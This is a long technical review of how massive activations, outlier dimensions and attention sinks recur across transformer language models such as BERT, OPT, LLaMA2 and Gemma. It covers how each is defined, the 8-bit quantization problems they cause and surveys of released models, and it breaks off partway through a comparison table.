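# How consistently massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks recur across language models

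## What the three phenomena are and how they are measured

Massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks are three irregularities that researchers repeatedly find in transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models. A massive activation is a number inside the network that is hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical one. An outlier dimension is a column of numbers that are unusually high across much of a text. An attention sink is a word or punctuation mark, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of the network's attention although it carries little content. All three matter to engineers because extreme values reduce precision when a model stores its numbers in fewer bits (quantization), and to researchers who study a model's internals because the same values can dominate their measurements. Whether a finding carries over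 from one model to another depends a good deal on exactly what researchers measured.

### Inside a transformer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and predicts the next token at every position. For each token it keeps a running vector, called the residual stream. This vector has 4,096 coordinates in LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023 and that researchers in this area often test. Each coordinate is called a channel, or in many papers a feature dimension, and its value for a given token is an activation.

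LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers of two blocks each. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. In the pre-norm design, which most large language models use, a block reads a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the unnormalised original:

$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Block}(\text{Norm}(h))$$

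So a large value, once it is in the stream, stays there until some later block adds a value of opposite sign. LLaMA2 normalises with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size:

$$\bar{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\, g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of channels and $g_i$ is a gain that the model learns for each one. Multiplying the whole vector by ten leaves the result unchanged, so only direction matters. A single extreme coordinate changes the direction drastically. One value of 2,622 among 4,096 channels lifts the root mean square to at least 41. Before the gain is applied, an ordinary value of 0.2 at the same token shrinks to about 0.005, while the extreme value stays above 50. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) plots this step in LLaMA2-7B and shows a vector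 with two distinct non-zero entries and the rest close to zero.

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in LLaMA2-7B. In each head every token has a query vector and a key vector, and the head scores the query of token $i$ against the keys of all tokens up to and including $i$. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j} = 1$$

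where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights sum to one whatever the scores are, so a head cannot ignore everything. When no token is relevant the weight still has to land somewhere, and Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, call this a widely discussed explanation of why sinks exist at all.

### Massive activations

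The generally used definition of massive activations comes from Sun and colleagues. They count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is "at least or around" 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state, meaning the residual stream of all tokens at one layer. They call this definition loose, but *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still uses their two defining properties, that such values are very few (typically under ten) and that they exceed the rest by orders of magnitude.

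In LLaMA2-7B, the four largest activation magnitudes at a middle layer are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at that layer, and Sun and colleagues count at most four of them as massive. Their rule is loose enough that it's unclear whether the fifth-largest, 157, qualifies. It exceeds the minimum of 100, but it is roughly 800 times the median, and the rule requires "around 1,000" times.

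All four massive activations occur in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. A text with neither has only two, both at the first token. The values barely depend on the input. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, whereas the standard deviation of a median-sized activation exceeded its mean.

### Outlier dimensions

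An outlier dimension is a channel with unusually large values across many tokens. The usual test comes from *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), a paper on 8-bit compression that uses the term "outlier feature". A channel passes if its magnitude reaches 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions. Dettmers and colleagues chose the two percentages so that exactly one channel would qualify in their smallest model, which has 125 million parameters. They looked at the attention projections and the first layer of the feed-forward block, which mostly take normalised input in a pre-norm model. The threshold of 100 for massive activations applies to the raw residual stream, so the two thresholds are not directly comparable.

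Sun and colleagues ran this test on LLaMA2-7B, adding the condition that a channel pass on more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier dimensions, and neither 1415 nor 2533 was among them. LLaMA2-13B had 25, again with no overlap with its massive activation channels. This follows partly from the definitions, because a channel that is large at only two of 4,096 tokens covers 0.05% of positions, too few to reach the 6% threshold. The test also shows that these channels do not exceed 6.0 at ordinary tokens often enough to qualify.

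The separation is less clean in GPT-2 Medium, an older and smaller model. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) shows that some of its channels have large values at every position and the most extreme value at the first, so both patterns occur in the same channel. The paper still argues that heavy attention to the first token and outliers across all tokens are unrelated and need separate remedies.

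Later papers often use the terms interchangeably or apply them to other parts of the network. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) groups extreme activations, extreme weights and extreme attention scores in LLaMA2-7B under one name. *SignRot* (2026) describes "massive outlier" tokens that serve as attention sinks, but locates them at the input to the down projection, the last matrix of the feed-forward block, rather than in the residual stream. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) distinguishes "systematic" from "massive" outliers, though it too finds the massive kind almost exclusively in down projections. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites the 8-bit paper by Dettmers and colleagues as evidence that massive activations are the main obstacle to low-precision computing, but that paper studied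 outlier dimensions. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the 6.0 rule as a threshold of six standard deviations, when it is actually a threshold on magnitude.

### Attention sinks

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turned the sink into a number, the sink ratio. For a text of $T$ tokens they first average the attention that token 1 receives in head $h$ of layer $l$, then count the heads in which that average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

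$$\alpha_1^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i,1}^{l,h}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}_1^{\epsilon} = \frac{\text{number of heads with } \alpha_1^{l,h} > \epsilon}{L \times H}$$

$L$ is the number of layers and $H$ the number of heads in each. Gu and colleagues use $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$. At that length, a head that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would score about 0.07, so 0.3 is roughly four times the even share. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. The ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, more steeply at stricter thresholds, so two published ratios are comparable only if both $\epsilon$ and $T$ match.

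LLaMA2-7B has a sink ratio of 92.47% on ordinary text, or about 947 of its 1,024 heads. The ratio is 90.13% on random tokens, so the sink does not depend on the text making sense. On a single token repeated 64 times, the ratio is zero. Gu and colleagues explain this result with a proof that, under this model's position encoding, identical opening tokens get identical hidden states, so every copy carries the massive activations and the attention disperses among them. A sink ratio of zero can therefore occur with massive activations at every position.

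The ratio also covers only the first token, so it excludes the heavy attention that Sun and colleagues found on the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B. It does not check whether the token is uninformative either, although Su and colleagues require a sink to be uninformative as well as heavily attended.

Su and colleagues use a different criterion, under which a token is a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average total by a large factor, for instance 1,000. Each token's attention weights sum to one, so the average total received is always one, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the text. With a factor of 1,000, no token in the 64-token texts of Gu and colleagues could count as a sink.

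### How the measure changes the verdict

Absolute thresholds fail most clearly in small models. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) measured Pythia, a family of nine models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. In the smallest, Pythia-14M, the largest activation stays well below 100 and reaches only 83 times the median, compared with 2,350 times in the 1.4-billion model and 3,200 times in the largest. Pythia-14M therefore has no massive activations under the standard definition. Its layer 3 still shows the same kind of isolated spike, so Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues dropped the thresholds and tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median. Gu and colleagues also found attention sinks in Pythia-14M, so the model appears to have sinks without massive activations under the standard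 definition, but has both under the relaxed measure.

The test for outlier dimensions has the same weakness. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) applied the 6.0 rule to its own six-billion-parameter models and found no outlier dimensions. It then repeated Dettmers and colleagues' calibration on its smallest model, got a threshold of 4.2, and still found none in most variants. This recalibration makes the negative result much more believable.

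Relative measures depend on the choice of denominator. Sun and colleagues use the median over the whole hidden state, including all tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues use the median within the token that contains the peak, and the two can differ widely. Chen and colleagues found a peak of 7,968 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. That is three times the largest value in LLaMA2-7B, but the model fails their test because the median at that token is 13.9, which makes the ratio only about 574. Some verdicts also do not follow from the reported numbers. Chen and colleagues list Google's gemma-2-2b as passing with a peak of 2,992 and a median of 50.5, although its ratio of 59 is far lower than that of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

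The ratio and the magnitude can move in opposite directions during training. McClendon and colleagues trained a 51-million-parameter model for 40,000 steps and tracked both at its fifth layer. The ratio climbed throughout, to about 400. The largest activation peaked near step 20,000 and then declined, but the ratio kept rising because the median fell faster. They therefore report channel magnitude, ratio and the root mean square of the whole token separately.

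### Five things that may or may not replicate

Saying that a phenomenon "replicates" can mean five different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. In Sun and colleagues' measurements, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B agree on some of the five and differ on others, even though they come from the same developer and generation.

| Level | What would have to match | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
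|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some values pass the definition | Yes, up to four | Yes, two |
| Depth | The layer where they first appear | Layer 2 | Layer 4 |
| Token | The position that carries them | First token, and first full stop or line break | First token only |
| Channel | The coordinate number | 1415 and 2533 | 2100 and 4743 |
| Function | What the model loses without them | Performance collapses | Performance collapses |

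Whether a phenomenon exists in a model is the easiest level of recurrence to establish, but also the most sensitive to the choice of threshold. For models of different sizes, it may be fairer to compare the depth at which the phenomenon appears as a fraction of the network's total depth than as a layer number.

Which tokens have massive activations can depend on how the experimenter prepares the text. Many models accept a special marker at the start of a sequence, and papers differ on whether they include it. Sun and colleagues found that adding the marker left the positions of massive activations unchanged in the two LLaMA2 models but moved some of them in Mixtral-8x7B. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B an ordinary first token does not always trigger a massive activation. When the marker is added, it has a massive activation and the first delimiter no longer does. Two teams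 could therefore identify different sink tokens in the same model just because only one of them included the marker.

A channel's number has no meaning outside its own model, so two independently trained models have no obvious reason to have massive activations in the same channel. A match is therefore a reason to suspect that the models are related. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have massive activations in channel 2070, which Sun and colleagues took as a hint that Mixtral was initialized from Mistral's weights. If so, the two models count as one observation.

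Function is the only level that measurement alone cannot establish. It has to be tested by changing the activation values and observing how the model's predictions change. Sun and colleagues examined the activations of 25 language models and ran this experiment on two of them.

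## First reports from BERT studies and from 8-bit compression

Two groups came across sinks and outlier dimensions while working on different problems. From 2019, interpretability researchers were studying BERT, which Google released in 2018, to find out what it had learned about language. From 2021, engineers trying to run models in 8-bit numbers found that a few channels ruined the result. The groups worked largely separately, but for the first few years they mostly examined the same few downloadable models, so their agreement is better evidence that the measurements were right than that training regularly produces outliers.

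BERT differs from LLaMA2 in two ways that matter here. It learns by filling in masked words, so its attention runs in both directions. It also normalises after each block instead of before (post-norm), so it has no unnormalised residual stream:

$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h + \mathrm{Block}(h)), \qquad \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta_i$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates, and the model learns a scaling factor $\gamma_i$ and a bias $\beta_i$ for each channel. Because $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are the same for every token, an extreme bias shifts its channel throughout the text.

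### Heads that attend to the separator

In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and measured how its 144 heads distributed attention. Each passage had at most 128 tokens, including a marker at the start and a separator after each of its two paragraphs. In layers 6 to 10, the two separators together received more than half of the attention, compared with about 1/64 if it were spread evenly. Heads in early layers attended heavily to the opening marker, and heads in the last layers to full stops and commas.

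Clark and colleagues concluded that the separator works as a "no-op", a token that receives a head's attention when the head's function does not apply. In one head of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. Their results count against another possible explanation, that the separator holds a summary of the passage, which other tokens then read. If it did, heads should attend broadly when they process the separator, in order to collect the summary, but they put more than 90% of that attention on the separators.

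They then measured how much BERT's training loss would change if the attention to each token changed slightly. From layer 5 onward, where attention to the separator becomes high, this gradient is very small for the separator. That supports the no-op reading, but only for small changes in attention. It doesn't show what would happen if the heads had no separator to attend to.

Clark and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a second version of BERT, trained on lower-case text, and took it as a sign of a systematic cause. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) found that in the last layer the opening marker attends most to the separator on most tasks, and to punctuation on the others. But *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) reports very low attention to both markers when BERT models program code, so the result does not hold for every kind of text.

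### A few parameters that break BERT

Kovaleva, Rogers and Rumshisky, who had worked on the second of those 2019 papers, also helped discover outlier dimensions. Pruning studies had shown that one can delete a large share of a transformer's parameters with little harm. But in *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found that deleting certain parameters, less than 0.0001% of the total, does substantial harm.

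"BERT Busters" looked for outlier dimensions in the learned parameters rather than the activations. It counted a channel as an outlier dimension if, in at least half of the layers, the channel's scaling factor and bias in the final LayerNorm were both at least three standard deviations from the average. In BERT-base, channels 308 and 381 qualified, out of 768. The paper did not use the same thresholds for all six BERT-type models it tested. It lowered the requirement to a third of the layers for BERT-large, and to two standard deviations for RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained variant of BERT.

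A channel can pass this test even with an unusually small scaling factor. In layer 11 of BERT-base, channel 381 has a scaling factor of 0.185 against an average of 0.817, but its bias of 1.234 is the largest in the layer, and its activations are still extreme. The flagged channels had abnormally large values for up to 95% of tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text, so they are outlier dimensions in the sense that they affect many tokens.

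Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a channel by setting its scaling factor and bias to zero in every layer, which makes the layer output zero at that coordinate. In BERT-base, this changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. They compared the resulting loss with the average loss after disabling the same number of random channels, over 1,000 draws.

| Model | Channels disabled | Loss, intact | Loss, random channels off | Loss, outliers off |
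|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so it roughly doubles in BERT-small and rises about 350-fold in RoBERTa. The effect occurs in all six models, but its size varies greatly.

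Disabling the two channels also hurts performance on practical tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and then disabled both channels. Scores fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points, depending on the task, whereas disabling a random pair never lowered a score by more than 1.1. The two channels affect tasks differently. Disabling channel 308 alone lowered the score by 23.4 points on rating sentence similarity and 2.2 on judging grammar, while disabling channel 381 lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2. But when both channels were disabled before fine-tuning, no score fell by more than 2.9 points, so four passes over the task data are enough for the network to learn to do without them.

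Parameter size does not fully explain the harm. Zeroing the 24 largest biases in BERT-base, along with their scaling factors, raised the loss to 3.42, while zeroing the 24 bias and scaling-factor pairs in channels 308 and 381 raised it to 4.53. The outlier dimensions are distinctive because they recur at the same coordinate in layer after layer.

The evidence for other architectures is weaker. For ELECTRA, XLNet, BART and GPT-2, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled channels one at a time and picked out the most damaging. This search always finds a worst channel, so the result depends on how much more damage the worst channels do than the rest. The difference is clear in the first three models. Disabling two channels raised the loss from 4.8 to 8.1 in ELECTRA, from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet and from 3.1 to 4.4 in BART, which they tested on summarisation.

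In GPT-2, the loss rose only from 3.0 to 3.2. GPT-2 is the only pre-norm model of the ten, which makes it the closest to today's language models. Its layers do not end in a LayerNorm, so Kovaleva and colleagues instead zeroed the feed-forward output weights for a single channel, about 0.024% of the model. They attribute the small effect to the model's size, and report that disabling six channels together raised perplexity more than 300-fold. The GPT-2 result is hard to compare with the others because the intervention and the number of channels were different.

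In one study, researchers trained a BERT-medium from scratch and saved it every 2,000 steps to see when outliers appear. The scaling factors and biases began to diverge after about 50,000 steps, around when the loss began to fall. The finished model had one outlier dimension, number 417, while the published BERT-medium has two, so repeating the training can change how many outlier dimensions a model has.

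### Position or word frequency

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found outliers while studying the geometry of BERT's word vectors. Luo's and Kovaleva's teams each acknowledge the other's work as concurrent. In RoBERTa-base, Luo's team found that channel 588 holds the largest value of every vector, and that channel 77 holds the smallest value of 88% of them. Kovaleva's team lists the same two channels. For BERT-base, Luo's team reports channel 557, while Kovaleva's team reports 308 and 381. They may have used different files, since Kovaleva's team notes that copies of BERT-base from two repositories have their outliers in different places, some positive and some negative.

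Luo and colleagues attributed the outliers to position. BERT and RoBERTa add a learned position vector to each token, and in BERT the vector for the first position already has an outlier at channel 557. In RoBERTa, channel 588 is the largest coordinate in 99.8% of the position vectors from the fourth onward. Luo and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to predict a token's position from its hidden vector, and the outlier channels contributed most to its predictions. This result is less informative than it looks because they define a channel's contribution as the classifier's weight times the channel's value, so a channel with very large values scores high even with a modest weight.

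Their most direct test was to train RoBERTa-base twice on Wikipedia, with and without position vectors. The model with position vectors developed an outlier at channel 81, and the model without them developed none. But the model without them also could not tell word order, and its perplexity was 354.0 instead of 4.3. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether outliers need position information or a model that has learned the task.

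Kovaleva's team, however, set the input vectors of BERT-base, including the position vectors, to zero at the affected coordinates, and the distortion in later layers remained. The finished model therefore does not merely pass an outlier up from its input, although position vectors could still have started the outlier early in training.

A year later, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the removal experiment over five fine-tuning runs in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*. BERT-base fell from 84.5% to 58.4% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The replication was not fully independent, because Rogers took part in both studies, but it shows that the effect does not depend on a single fine-tuning run.

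Puccetti and colleagues then correlated the value of each outlier channel with how often the token occurs in text like BERT's training data. The correlation was much higher than for random channels. For channel 381 it peaked in the middle layers, where disabling the channel also did the most harm. Frequency may explain when channel 308 is large, but it does not predict where disabling the channel does the most harm, because the correlation was strongest in the early layers and disabling the channel hurt word prediction most in the late ones.

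*Outlier Suppression* (2022), a compression study, found that the outliers in BERT's channels 308 and 381 are sharpest at the special markers, at punctuation and at words like "the" and "of". All of these are frequent, but the markers and punctuation also have a special role, so the correlation doesn't show whether the outliers are due to frequency or to that role.

So Puccetti and colleagues intervened on the training data. They trained three BERT-medium models from the same initial weights:

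- The first saw a separator after every sentence. Disabling its worst channel, 378, lowered MNLI accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%.
- The second saw one separator per 256 tokens, about a tenth as many. Disabling the same channel lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 47.4%.
- The third saw text in which many frequent words had been swapped for rare ones. Its worst channel was 362, and disabling it only lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 74.4%.

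The third model supports the frequency account, although scrambling the text also made the model worse overall, a limitation Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge. The second model is harder to explain this way. If the separator's frequency were driving the outlier, fewer separators should have weakened it, but the damage got larger instead. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with a single outlier relies on it more.

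They also found two outlier channels in a vision transformer. Removing them cut accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9% on a task with 100 image classes but hardly affected accuracy on a task with ten. They found no outliers in a protein model or an audio model, and attributed this to the models' vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens.

Puccetti and colleagues also connected the outliers with the attention pattern that Clark's team had described. When they disabled channels 308 and 381 in BERT-base, the columns of heavy attention to markers and punctuation in layer 10 disappeared for an example text. Across 1,500 sequences, tokens with larger values in these channels also received more attention. The outliers and the attention pattern are therefore probably parts of one mechanism, at least in BERT.

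By this time three papers had reported channels 308 and 381, but all three had measured the same trained model. Separate training runs are better evidence of recurrence. Besides the runs above, Puccetti and colleagues examined a separately trained BERT-base and found two outlier dimensions, 218 and 674. Outliers appeared in every ordinary training run that these teams reported, but mostly in different channels. The exception is channel 378, which two models with the same starting weights and similar data shared.

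### How one large value ruins an 8-bit scale

An 8-bit integer can take 256 values. The simplest way to store activations in this form, called absmax quantization, uses the integers from −127 to 127 and stretches them to fit the largest value present:

$$q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{127}{\max|x|}\,x\right), \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{\max|x|}{127}\,q$$

The model stores $q$ and later recovers the approximation $\hat{x}$. Suppose that a vector's largest value is 2.0. The steps are then about 0.016 apart, and small values survive well. If one more channel has a value of 40, the steps grow to 0.315:

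| Original value | Recovered, largest value 2.0 | Recovered, largest value 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.094 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.504 | −0.630 |
| 1.1 | 1.102 | 0.945 |
| 2.0 | 2.000 | 1.890 |

All ordinary values now map to the 13 integers from −6 to 6, and any value with magnitude below 0.157 becomes zero. The outlier is preserved, so all the error is in the other channels. Clipping the outlier to 2.0 would restore their precision but remove a value the model may depend on.

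One remedy is to use several scales. In the matrix product $\sum_j X_{ij}W_{jk}$, $i$ indexes tokens and $j$ indexes channels. A separate scale for each token adds little computation because it can be factored out of the sum. It limits the direct rounding error from a massive activation to the one or two tokens that carry it, but it does little against an outlier dimension, which affects most tokens. A separate scale for each channel would solve that problem, but it stays inside the sum, so the hardware has to rescale repeatedly during the multiplication.

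Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021), working at the chip maker Qualcomm, reported in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* that converting BERT-base's weights and activations to 8 bits lowered its average GLUE score from 83.06 to 71.03. Converting only the weights gave 83.23, so the loss came from the activations. They then tested each type of activation by leaving it unquantized while quantizing the rest. Leaving out the sum after the feed-forward block raised MNLI accuracy from 42.67% to 82.56%, compared with 84.91% for the original model. Leaving out any other type helped far less. Most of the loss came from layers 10 and 11.

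Across many texts, the extreme values in that sum came from a few channels and occurred at the separator. Further analysis suggested that these outliers make most tokens in certain heads of the next layer attend to the separator. Bondarenko and colleagues had started from the outliers, whereas Clark's team had started from the attention patterns. Bondarenko's team found similar outliers in BERT-large, RoBERTa and two smaller related models, most of which other groups were also studying.

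### The claimed jump at 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers and colleagues looked for outliers in much larger models. They mainly studied a set of models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, which Facebook researchers had trained to predict the next token. They reported that outliers up to 20 times larger than other values first appear in about a quarter of the layers and spread gradually as models grow. They described a "phase shift" at around 6.7 billion parameters, after which outliers affect all layers and 75% of token positions. At that size, a sequence contains about 150,000 outlier values, all in only six channels.

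These channels are as important as those in BERT. Setting them to zero increased perplexity by 600% to 1,000% and reduced the attention weight on the most attended token by more than 20%. Removing the same number of random channels increased perplexity by about 0.1%.

The proposed remedy, LLM.int8(), splits each matrix multiplication in two. It keeps channels with any value of 6.0 or more, about 0.1% of them, in 16-bit precision and runs the rest in 8 bits, with separate scales for each token and each column of weights. In the 13-billion-parameter model, plain absmax quantization raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08. The finer scales alone reduced it to 16.48, and also keeping the outlier channels in 16 bits restored it to 12.45. This is good evidence that the outliers cause the rise in perplexity, because the split changes very little else.

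The evidence that size causes the outliers is weaker. The perplexity results cover five model sizes, with none between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, so they cannot locate a jump precisely. A fixed threshold can also make gradual growth look abrupt, because a channel is counted at 6.1 but not at 5.9. Even the smallest model was damaged by 8-bit storage, with absmax quantization raising its perplexity from 25.65 to 87.76. To rule out an artefact of one software framework, Dettmers and colleagues also looked for outliers in four of OpenAI's GPT-2 models and in EleutherAI's GPT-J. But all the models with 6.7 billion or more parameters came from Facebook, so the jump could depend on a shared training recipe.

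### Training recipe against size

A team at the AI company Cohere tested that possibility in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*. There was already reason to doubt it, because BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, tolerated 8-bit conversion much better than Meta's similarly large OPT. The team kept one architecture fixed at six billion parameters and varied four settings: weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step; gradient clipping, which caps the size of updates; dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training; and the 16-bit number format. The bf16 format covers a much wider range of magnitudes than fp16 but keeps fewer digits.

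They trained each variant for up to 75,000 steps and averaged its scores over eight tasks before and after 8-bit conversion:

| Setting varied | Value | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay (no clipping) | 0.1 | 65.99 | 65.96 |
| | 0.001 | 66.21 | 65.38 |
| Gradient clipping (weight decay 0.001) | Threshold of 1 | 65.37 | 65.65 |
| | None | 66.21 | 65.38 |
| Dropout | 0 | 65.93 | 66.11 |
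| | 0.8 | 51.17 | 50.93 |
| Number format (weight decay 0.01) | bf16 | 65.42 | 65.90 |
| | fp16 | 64.91 | 63.87 |

High weight decay, gradient clipping, no dropout and bf16 all performed better than the alternatives. The team then used this combination to train models of up to 52 billion parameters to completion. The largest scored 77.31 before conversion and 77.39 after, although the paper's introduction reports a loss of about a quarter of a percent, which doesn't match its table. OPT with 66 billion parameters drops by about 42% on similar tasks. Since a large model can avoid the problem, size alone cannot explain it.

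It is less clear which settings are responsible. The differences in the table are about one point at most, with a single run for each variant, and several scores rose after conversion, which suggests noise of up to half a point. More importantly, none of the variants failed the way OPT does, and the worst lost only 1.73%. Only the comparison with OPT shows a collapse, and OPT also differs from the Cohere model in its data, hardware and code. The Cohere team showed that a recipe without the collapse exists, but did not reproduce the collapse by changing the recipe.

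Outlier dimensions, as researchers usually count them, are also only partly linked to difficulty with 8-bit storage. At the recalibrated threshold of 4.2, the fp16 variant with low weight decay, which lost the most performance in 8 bits, had six outlier dimensions, covering 68% of positions. But a count based on standard deviations gave 55 outlier dimensions in the team's fully trained 410-million-parameter model, which loses very little in 8 bits. The team found no clear relation between any such count and the loss in performance.

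Engineers working on low precision in 2025 and 2026 mostly accept that a trained model has outliers and limit their effect. Common methods give each small block of numbers its own scale or rotate the vectors before rounding. Rotation can spread a single value of 40 across 4,096 channels, with a magnitude of 0.625 in each. Other engineers try to prevent outliers during training, for instance by using a different optimiser.

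## Surveys of released models

Downloading models that others have trained is much cheaper than training new ones to test a recipe, as the Cohere team did. From 2024, several teams ran the same measurement on many released models and found massive activations and attention sinks in nearly all of them. The models differ in which tokens carry the large values and in the layer where those values start, and a few do not fit the pattern at all.

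### Three classes of model

Sun and colleagues examined 25 models from eight families: LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral, Phi, MPT, Falcon, OPT and GPT-2. They report massive activations across all eight, always in a few fixed channels. The tokens vary more, and Sun and colleagues sort the models into three classes:

- In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token has massive activations.
- In LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, the first token has them, and so does the first "strong" delimiter, meaning a full stop or a line break.
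- In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also occur at other delimiters, such as commas, and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "from" and "of".

A model's family does not determine its class, since the three sizes of LLaMA2 fall into three different classes. Size does not explain the differences either, because the 13B model has fewer tokens with massive activations than the 7B. The boundaries between classes are also loose. Sun and colleagues sorted the models by looking at where the large values fell, and they name no class for LLaMA3 or OPT. Context also matters in LLaMA2-70B, where a "2" can have a massive activation in a date or a year but not elsewhere.

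Tuning a model to follow instructions has little effect on its massive activations. In the chat versions of LLaMA2 and Mistral-7B, they have nearly the same values and positions as in the original models. Mixtral-8x7B is a partial exception, because its massive activations at line breaks disappear after tuning.

### Models that do not fit

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models, including several families that Sun and colleagues had not covered. Thirteen have a feed-forward block that multiplies two branches together (a gated linear unit, or GLU), as in LLaMA2, and the other five have a simpler one. The paper's description of its method lists only 15 models, but its results also include three from Google's Gemma 3 family.

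Owen and colleagues ran every model with and without the beginning-of-sequence marker and strictly applied the threshold of 1,000 times the median. With the marker, 17 of the 18 models met the threshold.

OLMo-2-7B was the one surveyed model without massive activations. An earlier model from the same series, OLMo-7B-0724, does have them, so the same developer has produced models of the same size with and without them. This is the clearest evidence from released models that large language models can work without massive activations, but it doesn't show which change between the two models removed them.

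Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have massive activations only when the text opens with the beginning-of-sequence marker. The Gemma 3 models have them with or without the marker, but the activations are much smaller without it. Sun and colleagues left the marker out by default, so Gemma-7B and the two Gemma 2 models would have counted as exceptions under their procedure. Including the marker is probably the fairer test for Gemma, because all the Gemma models predict text worse without it.

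Owen and colleagues also found massive activations outside the usual tokens. In Falcon-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, some occur at content words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold". The effect of setting massive activations to zero also varies by model, from total collapse to almost no effect.

### Where the large values start

In LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, the massive activations appear within a single layer, stay nearly constant through the middle of the network and vanish near the end. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a separate team (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in seven Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They checked each block's output to find which block adds the large values.

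In the two LLaMA2 models, massive activations first appear at layers 2 and 4, the same layers that the 2024 paper reports. In the Qwen models, they first appear at layers 4 to 7. The onset ranges from 6% of total depth in LLaMA2-7B to 19% in Qwen3-8B. In all seven models, blocks in the last four layers cancel the massive activations by adding values of opposite sign.

Other families follow this pattern less closely. Owen and colleagues describe a gradual build-up over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT, and several separate steps in the middle layers of Falcon-2-11B. In Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma 3 models, the largest value tends to keep rising with depth. Owen and colleagues suggest this may be because these models normalise both before and after each block.

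The table combines the three surveys. A dash means that the papers only plot the value or do not report it.

| Family | Massive activations | Largest value | Onset | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Present | – | – | First only |
| OPT | Present | – | Gradual | – |
| MPT | Present | – | – | First only |
| Falcon | Present | – | Small steps (7B), several steps in middle layers (Falcon-2-11B) | First, delimiters and weak words (40B); also content words (7B) |
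| Phi | Present | – | Gradual (Phi-2) | First, delimiters and weak words (Phi-2) |
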